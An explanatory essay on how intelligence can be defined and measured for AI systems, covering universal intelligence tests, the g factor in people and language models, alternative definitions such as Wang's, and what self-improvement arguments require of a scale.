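In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave 20 students and staff of a university department a simplified version of this test, with fixed levels and no time pressure. The players saw between three and nine coloured squares and moved from one to another. Two characters, Good and Evil, also moved around, each repeating a fixed pattern. Good left positive rewards on the squares it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The players had to work out which was which, so the designers gave the characters neutral symbols. The seven exercises had 350 moves in total, about 23 minutes at four seconds a move.

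The other subject was *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and corrects the table after every move.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (random play averages 0) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference in average reward was not statistically significant. With only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction, but almost anyone would have expected a large one. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that their test was probably not general enough.

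Q-learning had help, because the researchers picked its two settings from 400 combinations after about four billion practice moves, while the people started without practice. That choice supplies less than nine bits of information, but those bits can matter a great deal to such a simple learner. The people, though, could use what they learned in one exercise in the next.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly suspected the choice of environments. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, so the player gained nothing by trying to understand them as one would an opponent, and no exercise built on knowledge from an earlier one. The researchers wanted to give more weight to environments with social interaction and accumulating knowledge. According to the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, the team proposed more realistic weights, called the Darwin-Wallace distribution, the same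 year. Such weights would probably favour people, and we would need a reason for using them other than that they rank people first.

### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula. Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight commands, and they added a ninth that produces a random symbol. They generated environments by choosing program symbols at random until an end marker came up. This method automatically produces long programs less often, so a plain average of an agent's rewards approximates the weighted sum in the formula.

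For example, the program made up of a comma and two full stops reads the agent's last action and writes it out twice, first as the reward and then as the observation. The agent only has to find the action with the highest number.

Legg and Veness discarded the roughly 10% of programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, since some of these would never respond. They ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero. They also never had to calculate an environment's complexity. By their account, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test required running over two trillion others.

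They tested six agents, here from the lowest score to the highest:

- **Random** chooses every action by chance.
- **Freq** usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores what it observes.
- **Q(0)** is basic Q-learning.
- **Q(λ)** also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions.
- **HLQ(λ)** adjusts its own learning rate as well.
- **MC-AIXI** approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

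Legg and Veness expected this order. It held when each agent had 100,000 rounds in an environment, but with fewer rounds MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complicated model takes longer to learn. The original formula doesn't specify a number of rounds, so anyone running the test has to choose one, and that choice can change which agent comes first.

Other changes mattered less. The results were much the same with 2, 10 or 20 possible symbols instead of 5, and when the reward and the observation swapped places. This is somewhat reassuring after Hibbard's chess machine and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic one. But all these variants are closely based on one language, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point. The ranking was also easy to get right, like Legg and Hutter's own ranking of simple agents.

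### Why such tests are hard to use

Random programs make poor test questions. Legg and Veness found the environments generated by programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many from programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them. Nearly 40% of their programs had ten symbols or fewer. Some of the longer programs must be games that people would enjoy and learn from, but a sample of 10,000 is extremely unlikely to include one.

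*Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests sampling games instead, using a description language that makes interesting games more likely. ARC-AGI-3 goes further and uses games written by hand. Both approaches give more informative tests, but the tasks then reflect what people find interesting, which the formal definitions were supposed to avoid.

Time is another obstacle. At four seconds a move, 100,000 rounds in one environment would take a person more than four and a half days without sleep, and 10,000 environments would take about 127 years. People can therefore take only a much shorter version, and the results for MC-AIXI show that shortening the test can change the ranking.

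Even with a fixed time budget, a tester must decide which part of the session to score. Averaging performance over the whole session penalises an agent for exploring, while scoring improvement means an agent can do well by deliberately starting badly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* proposes letting the agent practise for as long as it likes within the budget and then announce that it is ready. Only its performance after that point counts, and it can't go back to practising. An agent that needs no practice can start at once, so the method suits very different agents.

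The tester also has to decide how each subject will see the task and respond to it. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of Stephen Hawking, whose slow and limited means of communication would have severely hindered him on a conventional intelligence test. A poor score would have reflected his communication equipment rather than his ability.

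In the experiment with Good and Evil, the algorithm received each situation as a ready-made entry for its table, while people had to interpret symbols on a screen. The neutral symbols were fair in that they gave no hints, but they also prevented people from using much of what they already knew. A more familiar display would have favoured people, and no display is neutral enough to be a standard for measuring the bias of the others.

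### Testing language models

Language models remove part of the interface problem because they can read the same letter sequences that people do. In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues introduced an open-ended test of this general kind for leading AI models. Its problems become steadily more complex, and it measures compression and prediction instead of asking questions with answers chosen by people. The compression experiments of Delétang and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues are related because they measure how closely a language model approaches an ideal predictor.

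A tester can keep generating new sequences, so no model can have memorised them all. But developers can also train models on generated sequences, as they may have done with the ARC puzzles. A high score might then show only that a model is good at the patterns the generator produces.

A model that can write and run code could solve C-test items by blind search, in what Achille and Soatto call the savant regime. At a billion programs per second, a computer could run the two trillion programs from Legg and Veness's example in about half an hour. Limiting the computing time would help prevent this, and so would using sequences too complex to find by search. But the tester uses the same kind of search to certify how complex a sequence is. If the search takes too long for the model, it may well take too long for the tester, who then knows only that the sequence is no more complex than the program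 that generated it.

### What does a surprising ranking show?

When an algorithm that few people would call intelligent scores the same as university staff, the test, the definition behind it, or our opinion of people may be wrong. We can check the test by bringing it closer to the definition, with more environments, longer sessions or a different interface. If the ranking changes, the test was at fault, as it was when MC-AIXI did poorly in short sessions.

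The tie between people and Q-learning may instead be roughly the result that the definition implies. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought longer sessions might only increase the algorithm's advantage, because it needs many moves to learn. Legg and Hutter had already suspected that some learning algorithms might not score far below people on their measure. If both suspicions are right, we have to choose between the definition and our intuition that people are more intelligent than Q-learning.

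We should give up the intuition if the surprising scores turn out to predict something else, but so far they have not. Q-learning's score gave no reason to expect that it could learn a language or run a shop, and the IQ program's score of 96 did not predict how it would do on anything outside its puzzles. In these two cases, it seems right to keep the intuition and treat the measure as flawed.

Legg and Veness counted the expected order as a success for their test, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues counted an unexpected result against theirs. Each judgment is reasonable by itself, but if we trust a test only when its results match our expectations, we can't use it to correct those expectations. To justify more trust, the test's ranking of two unfamiliar systems would have to correctly predict which would be better at learning a job that neither had tried.

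## Is there one quantity to define at all?

A test score can predict how well a system will learn an unfamiliar job only if different abilities tend to go together. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong questioned whether they have to. He suggested that the term "general intelligence" combines many abilities, and that the simplicity of the idea may have made people too ready to expect machines that have it. Since the 1950s, AI researchers had aimed at general intelligence but kept producing programs that were good at one thing, such as chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

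That part of his case is less convincing now that a single language model can write code, translate and prove theorems. His numerical example has held up better. He scores each mind from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplies the three scores to get its power, because a mind with almost none of one ability would probably lose to a more rounded rival. He then supposes that three very different minds take equal effort to build. The last two columns of the table combine the same scores in other ways.

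| Social, spatial, scientific | Product | Sum | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 | 45 | 5 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 | 110 | 5 |

The social specialist has the most power, so anyone who wanted a powerful mind would build that one. But if we judged each mind by its weakest ability, the all-rounder would come first. Even if we knew every ability exactly, we would have to choose a rule before ranking the three minds.

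Connecting several specialists can lower the product if the parts interfere with each other. In Armstrong's hypothetical example, joining a social specialist to a spatial one yields scores of only 21, 21 and 5. Their product is 2,205, which is less than either specialist had alone. If the two joined perfectly, it would be 50,000.

A commenter, Wei Dai, asked why evolution had not filled the world with specialised minds if they were so much more efficient. People can become chemical engineers or programmers, though no species evolved for either job. Armstrong answered that most animal minds are highly specialised, and that people owe much of their success to building on what earlier generations learned. Both points seem right, but neither explains how one kind of brain can learn so many trades.

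### Replacing "intelligence" with "magic"

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, the blogger XiXiDu proposes deleting the word "intelligence" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", to see how much it contributes to the argument. If we shorten "an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" to "an AI will invent nanotechnology", the prediction is the same, and we still have no idea how the AI would do it.

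One reader replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start, just as saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. Both explanations exclude alternatives, even though neither is the deepest available.

Another reader doubted that we could tell a brilliant general from a lucky one. An average general has a 1 in 16 chance of winning four even battles in a row. If one general in 100 were good enough to win every time and the rest were average, a general who won four in a row would have only about a 14% chance of being a brilliant one. We would also not know whether the general's skill extended beyond tactics.

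The exercise helps catch empty explanations, but deleting the word can also remove part of a claim's meaning. Saying that an *intelligent* machine will invent nanotechnology implies that the machine would find another route to its goal if nanotechnology proved impossible. This assumes that many abilities go together, which needs evidence. The reader who defended the word offered some, pointing out that a dog, a chimpanzee or a five-year-old would make a terrible general, chess player, mathematician and chef.

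### Different verdicts on the same system

In a 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones argues that the choice of definition for artificial general intelligence (AGI) determines whether a system qualifies. As a test case, the paper applies five kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Is the claim correct? |
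|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | yes |
| Ability to replace human workers | undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Level on a scale of depth and breadth | no |
| Match with a profile of human abilities | no |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | no |

Aguilera Briones scored everything alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and calls the result a demonstration, not a validation. The last verdict might well be different now that a model has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

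The definitions also leave choices to whoever applies them. "Better than a human" could mean better than the median adult or better than an expert, and someone who picks the tasks can usually find some that a favoured system does well.

Aguilera Briones concludes that the three leading definitions measure different quantities. Their different verdicts don't prove this by themselves. A child can be tall enough for one fairground ride and too short for another, although both rides measure height. To find out, we need to know whether the definitions rank systems differently. Psychologists have studied a similar question about people for more than a century.

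### The case for one quantity

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained these correlations.

One common way to estimate *g* is to put all the tests on the same scale and find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this one number typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the share is

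(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Ten tests that correlate at 0.45 therefore give a share of about 50%, while ten unrelated tests would give 10%.

The factor is also stable across different sets of tests. When researchers built such sets independently, the versions of *g* they got correlated at more than 0.95. *g* also predicts education, job performance and health. If any measured quantity should be called "intelligence", *g* is the best candidate.

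But the correlations don't show that *g* is a single thing in the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that they could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent components and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 components, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. We would find a strong general factor even though the components are independent.

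Abilities might also help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, and the general knowledge she gains makes the next book easier. Krakauer therefore separates *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Almost everyone accepts that the pattern exists, but its cause is disputed.

### Why it doesn't extend to all minds

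Even if *g* had a single cause in people, it would not provide a scale for comparing a person with a dog or a machine, because the calculation uses only differences between the people tested. Nearly every adult can follow a simple conversation, so a test of that would contribute almost nothing to *g*, even though it would be one of the most informative tests for comparing a person with a dog.

The correlations can also disappear or reverse in another population. If three programs each score 100 on a different task and 0 on the other two, any two of the tasks correlate at −0.5, so there is no general factor. Armstrong makes the same point about AI when he calls *g* a misnomer, because it reflects correlations among human abilities that need not hold for machines.

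Readers of his post discussed a sports quotient as an analogy for intelligence. A person who weighs 150 pounds will beat one who weighs 500 pounds at tennis, sprinting, basketball and most other sports, so we could give each person a rough score for general athletic ability. We could use the score to help pick a school team, but not to decide whether a horse is a better athlete than a dolphin.

Researchers have found evidence of a general factor in mice too, so the pattern isn't unique to people. But a mouse's score only measures how well it learns compared with other mice, and the two calculations provide no way to convert points on the mouse scale into points on the human scale.

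### Is there a g factor in language models?

Researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis with language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls this analogy mathematical rather than cognitive.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores on standard benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used multiple-choice puzzles from a public leaderboard, and Krakauer used major models released since 2019. The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models.

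| | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | a single general factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 sets of puzzles | average correlation of 0.64 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | one component accounts for 90% |
| Epoch AI | at least 5 per comparison | 17 benchmarks | median correlation of 0.73 |

If every pair of Kearns's puzzle sets correlated at 0.64, one component would account for about 66% of the variation, a larger share than is typical for people. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. A model that is good at one kind of task is therefore usually good at others too.

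Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most human abilities, and nobody has done the same for AI.

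### Could size and training explain it?

Bigger models tend to do better at everything, so the common factor might just reflect size. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is a proxy for scale. A standard analysis of the puzzle scores produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. When Kearns let size influence the factors and replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves, the analysis produced three factors instead, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

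Two of Kearns's results count against this reading. Allowing for size lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, which still implies a component of about 51% if all pairs are equally correlated. When Kearns used the curves without including size, the three main factors had almost the same shares as before, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change in the shape of the curves, not the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

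Training data could explain much of what remains, because two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text. Release date could also contribute, because later models are better at almost everything. Similarly, if we tested six-year-olds and adults together, reading ability would correlate strongly with shoe size, because both increase with age. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the largest component fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains part of the pattern but not most of it.

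Krakauer also thinks the general factor has weakened since models began to specialise in reasoning. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. But the second figure comes from four models, and when Krakauer instead added models to the sample one by one, the share never fell below 90%. Establishing whether the factor has weakened would take much more data.

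If size and training did explain the factor, there could still be a single quantity. They might be why some models are better at everything, just as practice and good coaching might be why some athletes are. But the factor would then describe how companies currently build language models. A huge model trained only on chess would break the pattern, and so would Deep Blue.

Comparing models with people shows how much the pattern depends on who takes the tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a memory game in which players search for tokens hidden in boxes. People averaged 0.900 when they had to remember their earlier moves and 0.981 when they could see them, so remembering was their main difficulty. The models could always see their earlier moves, but several scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers described the same boxes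 in words.

People and models also differed in which version of a pattern puzzle they found harder. When asked to find the missing piece of a pattern, people scored 0.814 with pictures but only about 0.44 with strings of symbols, while the best models of 2025 did better with symbols than with pictures. Only 11 people took part in the memory game and 9 in the symbol puzzle, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the same test can measure different things in people and models.

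### A ranking without units

A common factor ranks models but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models even when no single benchmark suits them all. Lewis (2026) compares the index with IQ in *General capability*. An increase from 85 to 100 on an IQ test need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130, because the statistical method sets the size of the steps.

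Lewis wants a scale like Celsius, on which each extra degree means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, we can't say whether progress is speeding up. Benchmark scores don't provide one, since getting 6 questions out of 10 right instead of 4 doesn't mean someone is 50% better at mathematics. Ratings based on wins and losses have equal steps, but only as measures of the chance of beating an opponent.

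### Do uneven results rule out a single scale?

AI systems can perform very unevenly across tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues found that GPT-5 got nearly full marks in a memory game when the game's boxes were described in words, but solved only 54% of multiple-choice symbol puzzles.

A single ability can produce such a gap if some tasks are harder than others, and people found the symbol puzzles harder too. We don't need two kinds of algebra ability to explain why a student gets 80% in an easy exam and 20% in a hard one. We learn more from what happens when a system improves. In the simplest statistical model with a single ability, every improvement multiplies the odds of success on all tasks by the same factor. If a system's success rate on a hard task rose from 20% to 50%, its odds of success would have quadrupled, so its success rate on an easy task should rise from 80% to about 94%. If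 the easy-task rate stayed at 80%, we would need at least two abilities to explain the results.

We could also look for models that have opposite strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weak example. Besides the large common component, the data contain a second one, "Claudiness" (after Anthropic's Claude models), which is high for models that are good at tasks requiring independent action but worse at vision and apparently mathematics. This second component is small and only borderline significant, so a single scale still describes most of the differences between these models.

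GPT-5's results cast doubt on comparisons with people because they show that "human-level" is not a single point on the scale. GPT-5 beat the human average of 43% on the multiple-choice symbol puzzles but scored far below people in the memory game when it had only pictures.

### Wang's alternative: adaptation

Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", without using performance scores. This definition sets three requirements for a system. It must be *finite*, with limited speed and memory to manage. It must work in *real time*, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value if they are late. It must also be *open*, able to cope with any task, even one that is unlike anything it has seen or conflicts with what it believes.

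Adaptation here means using past experience to handle the future, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A farmer who plants early because the last ten springs were warm is adapting, even if frost then kills the crop. On this view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability. A calculator never gets a sum wrong, but it has no intelligence because nothing that happens to it changes how it works.

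Wang accepts that a fixed system can beat an intelligent one. Instinct or an ordinary program is simpler and more efficient when the environment hardly changes, and nothing works when it changes completely at random. Intelligence helps between these extremes, where the past is a useful but imperfect guide.

Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls this the most important definition of intelligence so far, because it centres on working out what to do in new situations. But he finds "adaptation" too loose, since sand adapts to the shape of a bucket and species adapt by natural selection. He therefore requires that someone, possibly the system itself, can add constraints at will. A person can be told to wash the dishes without breaking any, before noon, or both, but evolution can't accept such instructions.

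The amendment excludes sand, but neither version provides a way to measure intelligence. Wang agrees that intelligence comes in degrees and that a definition should help determine the degree, but his definition gives no way to decide whether a system that adapts quickly to a few kinds of change is more intelligent than one that adapts slowly to many. It is better suited to its intended purpose of guiding people who are building a system.

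### A profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and 32 colleagues published in 2025, still measures intelligence but reports several scores. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Aguilera Briones reports that the paper found a jagged profile in AI systems, with strong results where knowledge was plentiful but critical weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories.

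Averaging a profile of scores loses information. If one system scores 9, 9 and 1 for knowledge, reasoning and memory, and another scores 6 for each, the first has the higher average. But if a well-educated adult scores 5 for each, only the second does at least as well as the adult on all three. An employer who needed someone to remember clients from month to month would want to see the separate scores.

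We can no longer rank every pair of systems, but that seems acceptable when neither is better at everything. The list of abilities is a harder problem, because the theory it comes from groups abilities that go together *in people*, and Kearns warns that applying the theory to language models can distort it. A person who can recite a long contract after one reading must have an excellent memory, but a model can do it because the contract is still in its prompt. The categories are still useful for asking whether a machine could replace a person, since human jobs require human combinations of abilities.

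### Intelligence as a process

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas object that the usual definitions of intelligence, whether they produce a score or a profile, begin with an agent, an environment and a goal that are already clearly separate. Solving a given problem is one kind of intelligence, but something had to pick out the problem first. A baby learning to talk, for example, starts without a list of words to master and gradually discovers that some sounds are words and that other people mean something by them.

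They therefore define intelligence as the process through which agents, boundaries and goals take shape. It depends on *coordination*, in which separate parts come to influence each other without becoming identical. In one example, people who speak different languages meet in a crowd. They talk more with those they understand, so groups form without anyone planning them.

Weinbaum and Veitas sketch a measure of this:

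Int(P) = F(I(P), OC(P))

*I* is how strongly the parts of a system *P* affect each other's states, and *OC* is how many different ways the whole system can behave. An orchestra needs a good deal of both to play a symphony. If everyone plays at random, the players are independent, so *I* is low. If everyone copies the same note, the players are tightly connected but the orchestra can do very little, so *OC* is low.

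The score changes over time and may be highest while a system is still developing. But Weinbaum and Veitas don't specify *F*, the rule for combining the two numbers, so we can't yet use the score to rank anything. They also admit that a high score doesn't show that the parts influence each other in both directions, which coordination requires. Their criticism is stronger than their measure, and it applies particularly well to a company or a research community, where much of the work is deciding what the problem is and who should deal with it.

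### Does self-improvement need a single scale?

The lack of a single scale of intelligence doesn't matter for some arguments about the limits of AI. An essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, proposes using computational complexity theory instead, which classifies problems by how much work *any* program needs to solve them. If no efficient method exists for a problem, a more intelligent system can't find one. This is a sound way to find limits, but it doesn't help to compare two systems that both stay within them.

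The claim that intelligence could improve itself seems to need a scale of intelligence. The usual version is that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design an even more intelligent one, and so on. Wang objects that we can't meaningfully discuss this until "improving intelligence" has a reasonably clear interpretation.

One interpretation is narrow enough to avoid the problem. The loop only requires AI systems to be good at AI research and to use that skill to build systems that are better at it. They don't need to be good at poetry or even at most kinds of science. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's aim to safely build an automated AI researcher, and checking whether the company succeeds doesn't require a theory of general intelligence. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist,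 Jakub Pachocki, thinks the acceleration creates new dangers and wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

Even this narrow version involves several abilities, so weakness in one can limit it. Suppose a research project spends half its time on writing code and half on analysing results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and the analysis no faster, the project is only about 1.8 times faster. To predict how strong the loop will be, we need to know which parts of the work are slowest, which a single score would not show.

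Armstrong's example also shows that a system needn't be good at everything to be dangerous. He thought the most effective and dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area. He also thought self-improvement might be easier in a narrow domain. A reader replied that a narrow system has only one plan, which has to work, while a general system can search through many. This is a good reason to worry more about general systems, but it doesn't justify ignoring a narrow system whose one plan is good enough.

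Other versions of the argument do require abilities to be correlated. The inference that a machine that has become superb at AI research will also be superb at persuasion or military strategy relies on something like a *g* factor for machines. The correlations between abilities across language models give this inference some support, but they are weaker evidence about a system that redesigns itself, because it might stop resembling the models in the sample.

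Claims about amounts of intelligence need the strongest kind of measurement. To say that a machine will be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, or that each generation of machines will improve by more than the last, we need a scale with equal steps that covers everything being compared. Neither *g* nor the Epoch Capabilities Index has equal steps. We can still predict, without such a scale, that the tenth generation of machines will do in a day the research that took the first a year, because we could check that by timing the research.
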